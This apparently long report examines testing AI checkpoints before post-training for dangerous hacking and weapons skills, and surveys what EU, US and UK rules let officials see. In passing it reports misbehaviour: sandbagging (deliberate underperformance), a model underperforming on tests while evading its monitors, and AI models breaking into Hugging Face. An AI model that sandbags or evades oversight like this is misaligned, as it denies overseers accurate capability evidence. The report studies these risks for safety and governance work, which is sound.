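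The results in the last column of the table are less clear. Removing refusals should have produced more correct answers to the open questions, but only one of these models improved, by about three questions. Bowen and colleagues have little confidence in that measure, partly because their automatic grader made mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can refuse questions and still have weapons-related knowledge, but it doesn't show how much practical help the models would give if they didn't refuse.

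A tester who has only a finished assistant must first remove its refusals, and it can be hard to tell whether this worked. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta tested Llama 3.1 "without guardrails", yet the model still refused some requests. They also criticize Anthropic for testing a "low-refusal" model without stating how often it refused. A checkpoint saved before post-training has had no refusal training, so the tester can skip this step. The tester should still count refusals, because the checkpoint may occasionally refuse if its training text included conversations with AI assistants, especially once the developer has added instruction data.

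Early checkpoints also seem unlikely to underperform on purpose. No one appears to have published evidence of this behavior, known as sandbagging, in a model before post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) did find one precursor in Olmo 3 base models, whose activations already distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations to some extent. But fewer than 1 percent of the base models' answers showed any sign, even an ambiguous one, that the model had recognized a test, compared with between 3 and 4 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Larger base models trained on more recent text, which includes more discussion of AI testing, could behave differently.

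### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a checkpoint succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

| Failed attempts, with no success | True rate could still be as high as | Chance of seeing a success if the true rate is 1% |
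|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 3 percent. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would fail all 100 attempts 37 percent of the time. Even rarer successes can matter if an attacker can try many times. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a test of 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of showing at least one success, while an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance.

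The bound is often weaker than it looks. If a tester gives a model 20 attempts at each of five hacking challenges and every attempt fails, the 3 percent bound applies only to the model's average success rate across the five. For any single challenge, the bound is 14 percent. If the grader misses half of all successes, for instance because of formatting, the bound on the average doubles to about 6 percent. And if the software always picks the model's most likely next token, 100 attempts at one task usually produce the same output, so they count as one attempt.

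More attempts also can't correct a bad setup, because the bound on the model's success rate applies only to the prompt, scaffold and time limit tested. Changing only the output format raised one base model's software-repair score from about 4 to 33 percent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, but still describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it used one simple scaffold and no elaborate search methods.

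### What a negative result must disclose

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a test configuration unless it describes how testers tried to elicit the ability. This applies most strongly to negative results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to specify the exact model version and describe the elicitation in sufficient detail. For a checkpoint, the version description should include how many tokens it had trained on, whether its learning rate was still high, and which kinds of data had not yet been used in training.

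The report should give the score for every prompt format the testers tried, including the ones that failed. It should also give the number of attempts per task, the resulting upper bound, and the limits on tokens, steps and time. For agent tests, it should describe the tools and scaffold and state how many runs failed because of formatting errors, loops or broken software rather than wrong decisions.

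Test reports need to describe fine-tuning in the most detail, because its results depend so much on the examples. Readers need to know how many demonstrations the testers used, who or what wrote them, whether they covered the dangerous task, and how many runs and settings were tried. Without those details, "We fine-tuned the model and saw no dangerous capability" could describe one run on harmless chat data or a month of work with expert hackers.

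Suppose testers report that a checkpoint failed all 25 attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks. These 1,000 failures put the average success rate below 0.3 percent, but the rate on any single task could still be as high as 11 percent. If the testers used one prompt format and no fine-tuning, the result is weak evidence of what someone who stole the checkpoint could achieve. The evidence would be much stronger if the same bounds held after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations of similar attacks, and the checkpoint made few formatting errors.

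The testers could also check their own methods. Before the review, a separate team could password-lock a harmless skill in a copy of the checkpoint and ask the testers to recover it. If the testers fail, their negative results on dangerous skills deserve little weight. Success would be some evidence that the methods work on that model, though an ability that nobody has locked may be harder to find.

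Some of these details could help attackers, so a developer may have to give them to a regulator privately and publish a summary. The report should also be dated, because *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, warns that post-training and scaffolding methods may improve radically after a test. A safety margin can cover some of that improvement, but a developer that keeps an old checkpoint should retest it when much better methods become available.

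## What have developers learned from testing models during training?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each realized before release that a model was unusually capable, and changed their plans. Both companies test models during training. But neither appears to have published a hacking or weapons score for a checkpoint from before post-training, so their experience is only weak evidence about how early they could have detected the danger.

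### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published the system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. For the first time, the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. An alignment review examines what a model tends to do rather than how much it can do. Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not cause damage when interacting with the company's own systems. The review went well, and an early version became available inside the company on February 24.

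Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview showed a "striking leap" in hacking ability over earlier models. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them by itself. Anthropic decided against a general release and offered the model to a few partners for defensive security work. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision.

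Anthropic also found that the model's overall gains were above the trend set by its earlier models. Extrapolating from those models would have underestimated this one, which is a good reason to test each new model during training.

### What the early signs revealed

The early signs correctly indicated a very capable model, and they came soon enough for Anthropic to take a precaution before most of its staff had access. But in its account of the decision, Anthropic doesn't say what the signs were or which stage of training produced them. They could have been an unusually low pretraining loss, high scores on ordinary benchmarks, or successful agent runs. A reviewer could have seen a low loss in the base model, but successful agent runs might have appeared only after weeks of reinforcement learning.

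Anthropic also describes the signs as evidence of general capability, not hacking skill. It responded by checking the model's behavior, which makes sense before a capable agent works on company computers. It would also have needed to run hacking tests to learn whether a thief could use the same checkpoint to attack others. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what such tests would have shown at that point. The version staff began using in February had presumably been through some post-training, so even a high score would not have shown how much of the skill was already in the base model.

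General strength was a poor guide to specific skills in biology, so nobody could have predicted Mythos Preview's mixed results from a warning that a very strong model was coming. It was the first model to nearly match leading experts on a new test of designing and modeling biological sequences. But it did worse than two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders. Experts also found that it tended to over-engineer its plans and was bad at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

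### Errors found late

Anthropic admits that, late in its evaluation process, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and overestimating how reliably it could monitor the model's written reasoning. It is not confident that it has found all such oversights.

Anthropic made this mistake even though it had the weights, the training data, and staff who used the model every day, and already suspected that the model was powerful. An outside reviewer, such as a regulator with a single checkpoint and a few weeks, would have less information and could more easily make the same mistake.

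Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's most concrete tests, so the company had to rely more on performance trends, which it calls highly noisy and backward-looking, and on employee reports, which it calls inherently subjective. For example, Anthropic had to judge whether the model's above-trend gains came from AI speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that the gains had other causes and that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research, but it was less confident than for any earlier model.

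These fallback methods would work badly on a base checkpoint. Employees can't judge a model's strengths as they would a colleague's if it only continues text, and a trend requires results from earlier models at the same stage of training. But a test that is too easy for the finished model may still be hard enough for its checkpoints, so developers should keep their old tests for use early in training.

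### Several snapshots and one reported score

Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and generally tests several of them. In its final risk judgment, it considers both the versions it might release and the trends it observed during training. It also uses these risk assessments to decide how, and whether, to continue training a model.

The system card includes much less of this evidence. Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the scores come from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place. But Anthropic ran the automated biology and chemistry tests on multiple snapshots and on a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each test.

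Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do, since a single snapshot may do badly by chance. But it doesn't show how the ability developed. Suppose three snapshots of one model score 30, 50 and 70 percent on a test, and three snapshots of another score 68, 70 and 69. Anthropic's method would give both models a score of 70, although the first was improving rapidly and the second had stopped improving. Reviewers would need all three scores and the date of each snapshot to work out when a danger could have become visible.

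Anthropic ran two kinds of biological tests on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot because they take a long time. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and in uplift trials, researchers measure how much the model improves people's work. Anthropic chose the snapshot using automated test results and its own knowledge of how the snapshots differed. The automated scores were similar, so it was confident that the earlier snapshot and the released model had comparable dangerous capabilities.

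In this case, a developer judged a frontier model's danger partly from an unfinished version. The method depends on the two versions being similar and on the automated tests detecting any important difference between them. If the last weeks of training had added a skill that those tests didn't measure, the slower trials would have missed it too. The snapshots were also probably far from base models, since Anthropic gave them search tools and agent software and used extended thinking in most tests, all of which work best after post-training.

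### Testing after set increases in computing power

Earlier safety policies called for testing at regular increases in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests after every fourfold increase, including partway through a run. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Testers were to fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities first, which would have made those tests much stronger than tests of an unmodified checkpoint. In an early comparison of three companies' policies, METR found that developers typically planned to test before deployment, during training and after deployment.

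A compute schedule is easy to audit, but it leaves long gaps late in training. Suppose a developer last tested a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute, and its next run will use 8 units. Under the doubling rule, it would test the new model at 2, 4 and 8 units, or after 25, 50 and 100 percent of the run. Under the fourfold rule, it would test at 4 units, halfway through, and would not have to test again until 16 units. Developers often add agent data between the midpoint and the end of a run, and neither rule requires a test in that period.

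The final stages of training can also use too little compute to trigger a test. Olmo 3's mid-training stage, for example, added 100 billion tokens to the 5.5 trillion used in pretraining, an increase of less than 2 percent. Adjusting for data quality could in theory make such a stage count for more, but the developer would have to run another test to measure how much the new data helped.

The raw compute used in training has also become a weaker sign of which models are at the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. A developer that improves its methods can build a much stronger model without the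 large increase in raw compute that an auditor might be watching for.

Under the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, when the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its latest risk report, it must publish an explanation of how the model changes that report's analysis. Tying this requirement to capability avoids the problem of measuring progress by compute, but outsiders may learn nothing about the checkpoints until the model is released.

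### How OpenAI assessed Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The evidence was preliminary, and the company was still training models of this class. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks later. It described its assessment in an update before the launch and said that only a group of testers would have access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

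By the launch on September 3, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first model to reach this level.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. After August 7, the company therefore extended its monitoring, which it had required only for reinforcement learning and evaluations, to every use of Astra with tools. If the company had tested only at launch, the August finding would have come too late to trigger these protections.

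OpenAI also slowed its training, partly because of the evidence about Astra and partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. As of August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller-scale training and tests to see how the model behaved.

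A small training run before a large one resembles the brief fine-tuning that researchers use to test checkpoints. OpenAI said its small runs were meant to study behavior and check its safeguards, but it could also run hacking tests on the same models. If their scores rose quickly, the company would have a warning about the full run. Flat scores would be less reassuring, because some skills appear only after long training.

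OpenAI's August account does not specify which version of Astra produced the preliminary evidence. The Critical threshold concerns a model that can act for long periods with tools, so the evidence probably came from post-training. The case shows that a developer can detect a dangerous capability and act on it before release, but it doesn't show that tests of the base model would have detected it.

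Like Anthropic, OpenAI now checks a model's behavior before employees can use it widely. It introduced an initial period of restricted use and "blocking" alignment evaluations, which can delay broader internal use of Astra models as coding agents. These checks come after the model has become an agent, so they give no protection against someone who steals the base model.

The Astra system card also gives a reason to keep earlier test results. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, mostly by instructing it to do so, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. In OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. Still, a checkpoint score from before the model could hide underperformance would be a useful comparison. If the finished model did much worse on a hacking test than its checkpoint, the developer would need to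 find out whether the cause was an ordinary loss of skill, a change in format, or deliberate underperformance.

### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It expects rigorous analysis to be harder for AI than for those technologies because complex new behavior can emerge at each level of capability.

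The financial news site Wallstreetcn gave more detail on OpenAI's measures in an article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. Discovering a problem that could invalidate the safety case also triggers a plan to pause all affected runs. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

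The guidelines apply to starting a run as well as continuing one, according to 卜. The start of a reinforcement learning run is a good time to review a checkpoint, because the base model is complete, or has had only a little supervised fine-tuning, and the developer has not yet used the computing power that reinforcement learning will take. A leader with a veto could ask for the base model's scores on hacking and weapons tests and an estimate of how much the planned training would raise them.

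However, the article lists three technical areas: alignment training, isolation of the model and live monitoring. All three concern what the model might do during training, and none tests what a thief could do with the base checkpoint. A safety case could show convincingly that a run won't get out of control without examining this risk. The dissent report could cover it, but only if its writer thought to include it.

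In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages, emphasizing isolation during research, alignment testing and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment during external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal requirements, applies its risk assessment to models deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. An undeployed base checkpoint would probably fall outside that process, although the Preparedness Framework could still apply.

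### Publishing pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic do publish one measurement from before post-training, pretraining loss. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of the loss for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased model from that month. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

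Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own chart, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). 机器之心 reports that the chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored clearly higher on a combined measure of capabilities than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Outsiders therefore learned that a stronger model existed before it had a release date. But each point on these charts is a different model, so the charts don't show how any one model improved from checkpoint to checkpoint.

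Loss has the advantage of not depending on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. For the same reason, it can miss most of what makes a finished model dangerous. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite being released almost three years apart. This suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A regulator tracking only loss would have seen little change as chatbots became capable agents.

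In the chart, loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. Hacking ability also rose sharply over this period, but post-training changed too, so the two trends don't show that lower loss caused the rise.

Comparing losses between companies is difficult because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,100. If the first has an average loss of 2.0 per token, the second has an average loss of 2.36, because the same total is divided among fewer tokens. The second model's loss is about 18 percent higher even though it predicts the passage equally well. Measuring loss per byte would fix this, but the companies would also need a shared text that none of the models had trained on. Mowshowitz notes a concern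 that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

A reviewer could not tell from loss alone whether a model can break into a network, even if the loss were perfectly comparable. In the same article, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers could start to work this out by running the same hacking and biology tests on their own old base checkpoints with known losses. Comparing the results with the scores of the finished versions would also provide the estimates of post-training gains that a safety margin needs.

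Anthropic already has part of this record, since it runs automated biology and chemistry tests on several snapshots of each model. However, Pachocki acknowledged that even the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and publishing a dated series of every test score would reveal more about how a company trains its models. A confidential report to a regulator would keep most of that information from competitors.

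## What do current rules let regulators see during training?

No official in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom routinely tests checkpoints from before post-training under a legal right to do so. EU officials can learn that a company plans a large training run. California receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. US federal and British testers see only what developers agree to show them. These arrangements also differ in what triggers them, whether they apply before training ends, and what officials can do with a warning.

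### How a trigger based on computing power works

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A common estimate for pretraining is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. By this formula, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold, 10<sup>25</sup>, and a hundredth of California's, 10<sup>26</sup>.

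A compute threshold suits early warning because a developer knows how much compute a run will use before training starts. Suppose a company plans to train a model that uses 200 billion weights per token on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The run will pass the EU threshold a third of the way through, but the company could notify officials on the first day. The run will not reach California's threshold unless post-training more than triples the total.

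However, officials can use the total only to decide which models to examine, because it doesn't show whether a model can break into a network or help with a weapon.

### Caputo's argument against relying on pretraining

Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that nearly every major law on frontier AI, in force or in draft, relies heavily on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities. While that assumption held, regulators knew which companies to watch, because few could afford enough chips. They could also roughly estimate how strong the next model would be by using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its computation and data.

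Caputo saw signs that this was ending. Returns from larger pretraining runs seemed to be shrinking, while new reasoning models improved by using more computation to answer each question. A threshold based on training computation doesn't count this extra computation. Caputo also warned that many more companies might reach the frontier if pretraining stopped giving the richest an advantage, leaving regulators with too many to watch.

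Part of this forecast now looks wrong. Pretraining had not reached its limit, since the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But training compute has become a less reliable guide to which models are most capable, because most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each to train, according to Anthropic. If Anthropic's figure includes all the computation that California's law counts, those models fall below the state's threshold.

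Small amounts of training can also matter a great deal. For example, fine-tuning MobileLLM-R2 on agent data gave it a skill at software repair that fine-tuning on reasoning problems did not, and such fine-tuning adds very little to the total computation. Caputo suggests that training on certain sensitive kinds of data could be an additional trigger, which would fit the evidence on agent and security data better.

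### The European Union's early notice

The EU AI Act has the earliest notification duty of the current rules. Its strictest requirements for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations belongs in this category, and the European Commission can add others. Caputo expected this threshold to matter more in practice than its status as a presumption implies, because officials with limited staff need a cutoff.

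Under Article 52 of the Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after the company learns that it will. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the condition, according to an explanatory passage in the Act. The company in the example above would therefore have to notify the Commission around the start of its run.

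The notice has to show why the model meets the condition, but it doesn't have to include scores from hacking or biology tests. It would give officials warning that a powerful model may be coming and time to prepare questions, without showing them what any checkpoint can do.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds tests during development. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also agree to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at earlier "trigger points". A company can define these points by the computation used so far, the stage of development, or other measures.

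Well-chosen trigger points could catch changes that a fixed compute schedule would miss, such as the introduction of agent data. But each company chooses its own points, and the lighter evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards for full ones. A quick multiple-choice test of a base model might satisfy the company's plan but reveal little about the model's hacking skill.

Signatories must describe their trigger points in a safety framework, which they give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They normally submit each model's report around the time the model goes on the market. Officials can therefore know when a company plans to test its checkpoints long before they see any results.

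The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, for which it can request access through an interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

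It is less clear whether the Commission could use these powers to obtain a base checkpoint. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But the duty to notify can start before training ends, and Article 55 requires companies to address systemic risks that arise from development. A company could argue that the exemption covers its unfinished models, and no published case appears to have settled the question.

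### California's rules on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or has started training one it intends to take past that level. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This answers part of Caputo's objection, but the total leaves out computation the model uses after training.

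Most of the law's duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, the risks of internal use, and how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

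California's law doesn't require a test at any particular point in training. A company has to publish summaries of its risk assessments only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so neither the public nor the state would normally see a checkpoint's scores during training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the EU Act, under which companies report directly to regulators.

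Internal use is the main exception to this focus on release. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

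A summary could warn the state about a model the company never plans to release, such as the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It is less likely to cover a base checkpoint that staff have saved but are not using. Summaries are also infrequent enough that a training run as short as Olmo 3's 56 days could begin and end between two of them.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, so a large developer has to consider what someone could do with stolen weights. But the company has to report a theft as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury, or harm on the scale the law defines as catastrophic. The company would then have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A thief could spend months fine-tuning a stolen base checkpoint before the law required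 the company to tell the state.

### What California can do with a warning

SB 53 gives regulators no power to test a model, demand a checkpoint or halt a training run. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could treat that as a minor expense, although a lawsuit might also damage its reputation.

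The penalty for breaking a framework could still make testing during training more common. If a company promises in its framework to test every base model for hacking skill, skipping the test becomes a violation. But a company worried about lawsuits might promise less, because companies write their own frameworks and can change them as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

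Whistleblowers may be the state's best chance of hearing about an alarming checkpoint early. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who had seen a base model's test results could do this weeks before the company had to send the state a summary. The employee would be taking a personal risk, and lawmakers removed contractors from the protection.

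*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. SB 53 does much more for trust than for verification. Officials can compare a company's documents and listen to its employees, but they can't run a test to check whether a reported score is right. *Trust but Verify* also says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

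### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

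The shorter deadline will help if an unfinished model causes an incident, such as breaking out of a test environment, but not if a model becomes dangerous during pretraining without causing one, because a high score on a test is not in itself an incident. As in California, the state relies mainly on company reports rather than its own tests.

The bill was once stricter. In November 2025, before the governor signed it, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised it for requiring companies not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Even that requirement applied to release and would not have given officials access to a checkpoint.

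### The federal reporting rule that no longer exists

The US government once had a mandatory rule that applied during training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The reports had to cover planned and ongoing training, the protection of model weights, and the results of safety tests.

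The order's reporting requirements would have given officials more regular information than they get now, but still only through reports. The order did not require companies to hand over checkpoints or wait for permission to continue training. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter, but it had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

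### Voluntary federal tests for hacking

The current federal arrangement classifies models by their hacking ability instead of the computation used to train them. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring that ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". This avoids the problem Caputo describes, because a model can qualify regardless of how much computation its training took. But someone has to test the model to find out whether it qualifies.

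The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains two voluntary provisions that bear on checkpoints. Developers can ask the government whether models "under development" meet the threshold, which could include a base model. Once a model qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order prohibits using the section that contains these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

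The 30 days would probably begin long after pretraining. Anthropic let staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and published its system card on April 7. If the framework had existed and the company had given partners access on April 7, the 30 days would have begun on March 8, which was 12 days after internal use started. A model that a company intends to use only internally has no release date from which to count back.

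Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the government finished the framework by its early August deadline. Many details remain confidential. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order has no public definition of a covered model and that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests would work on a model that only continues text, or whether the threshold leaves any margin for gains from post-training.

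Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the hacking tasks would let developers train on them and might help attackers. But the agencies could describe their elicitation methods and say which stages of training they have tested without releasing the tasks. The order also sets up no comparable process for biological or chemical weapons, even though testing a base model is more likely to reveal weapons-related knowledge than hacking skill.

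The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a separate federal body, also tests models by agreement. According to the accounting firm EY, it signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 for access to frontier models before release. "Before release" could mean any stage from an early checkpoint to a finished product awaiting launch, so an agreement would have to specify the stage to provide useful early warning.

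If a voluntary test produced an alarming result, officials could warn the company, prepare defenses and help choose which partners got the model first. The order gives them no new power to stop the training.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

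- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The first commitment applies directly to intermediate checkpoints, because monitoring capabilities during training requires testing unfinished models or using a substitute such as loss. But the Accord doesn't specify which tests to run or how often. The results go to the company's teams, auditor and board, and the company has no duty to send them to the government.

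In December, the companies agreed that each would form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

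The December statement may also have narrowed the subject. In the passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls "monitor the alignment of models" so that the models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet that aim by watching its agents closely, without asking how much a stolen base model would help an attacker. If the standards due in January include regular hacking and biology tests of base models, the Accord could produce the records that reviewers now lack, although the companies would still hold them.

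Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Officials can press a company that breaks its promises, but they cannot impose a legal penalty under the agreement.

### British testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body whose technical staff evaluate frontier models. Caputo argues that Britain has avoided many of the difficulties of writing rules for a changing technology by emphasizing expertise and relationships. The institute has tested models before release, including a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it examined with its US counterpart in 2024.

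No computing threshold or test score requires a developer to give the institute a model. Developers decide whether and when to provide access, and to which version. They could share the weights of a base checkpoint, and the institute's work on elicitation makes it better prepared than most regulators to test one. If it found something alarming, it could warn the developer and the British government but could not order the developer to stop training.

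In early 2025, the UK government was promising a law on frontier AI that year, but the AI Security Institute still relies on voluntary access. Developers may be more willing to share an unfinished checkpoint with the institute because it can't fine them for what it finds. However, they can also refuse when the results would matter most.

### Who can see a checkpoint before post-training?

| Arrangement | Legal force | What officials can learn before post-training | Can officials test the checkpoint? |
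|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding; signing the Code is voluntary | That a large run is planned or under way, and when a signatory intends to test | Legally unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The company's published framework, and any whistleblower's report | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | The company's published safety protocol, and reports of incidents | No |
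| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Whether a model the developer submits meets the hacking threshold | Only if the developer offers it |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary | Whatever its agreements with developers cover | Only if the developer agrees |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing that companies must report | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Whatever the developer shares | Only if the developer agrees |

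In practice, only the developer's own staff and any outsiders they invite can test a base checkpoint today. The auditors that companies are hiring under the Accord could also test one, but only if their contracts give them access to the weights during training.

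## How much warning would checkpoint review give?

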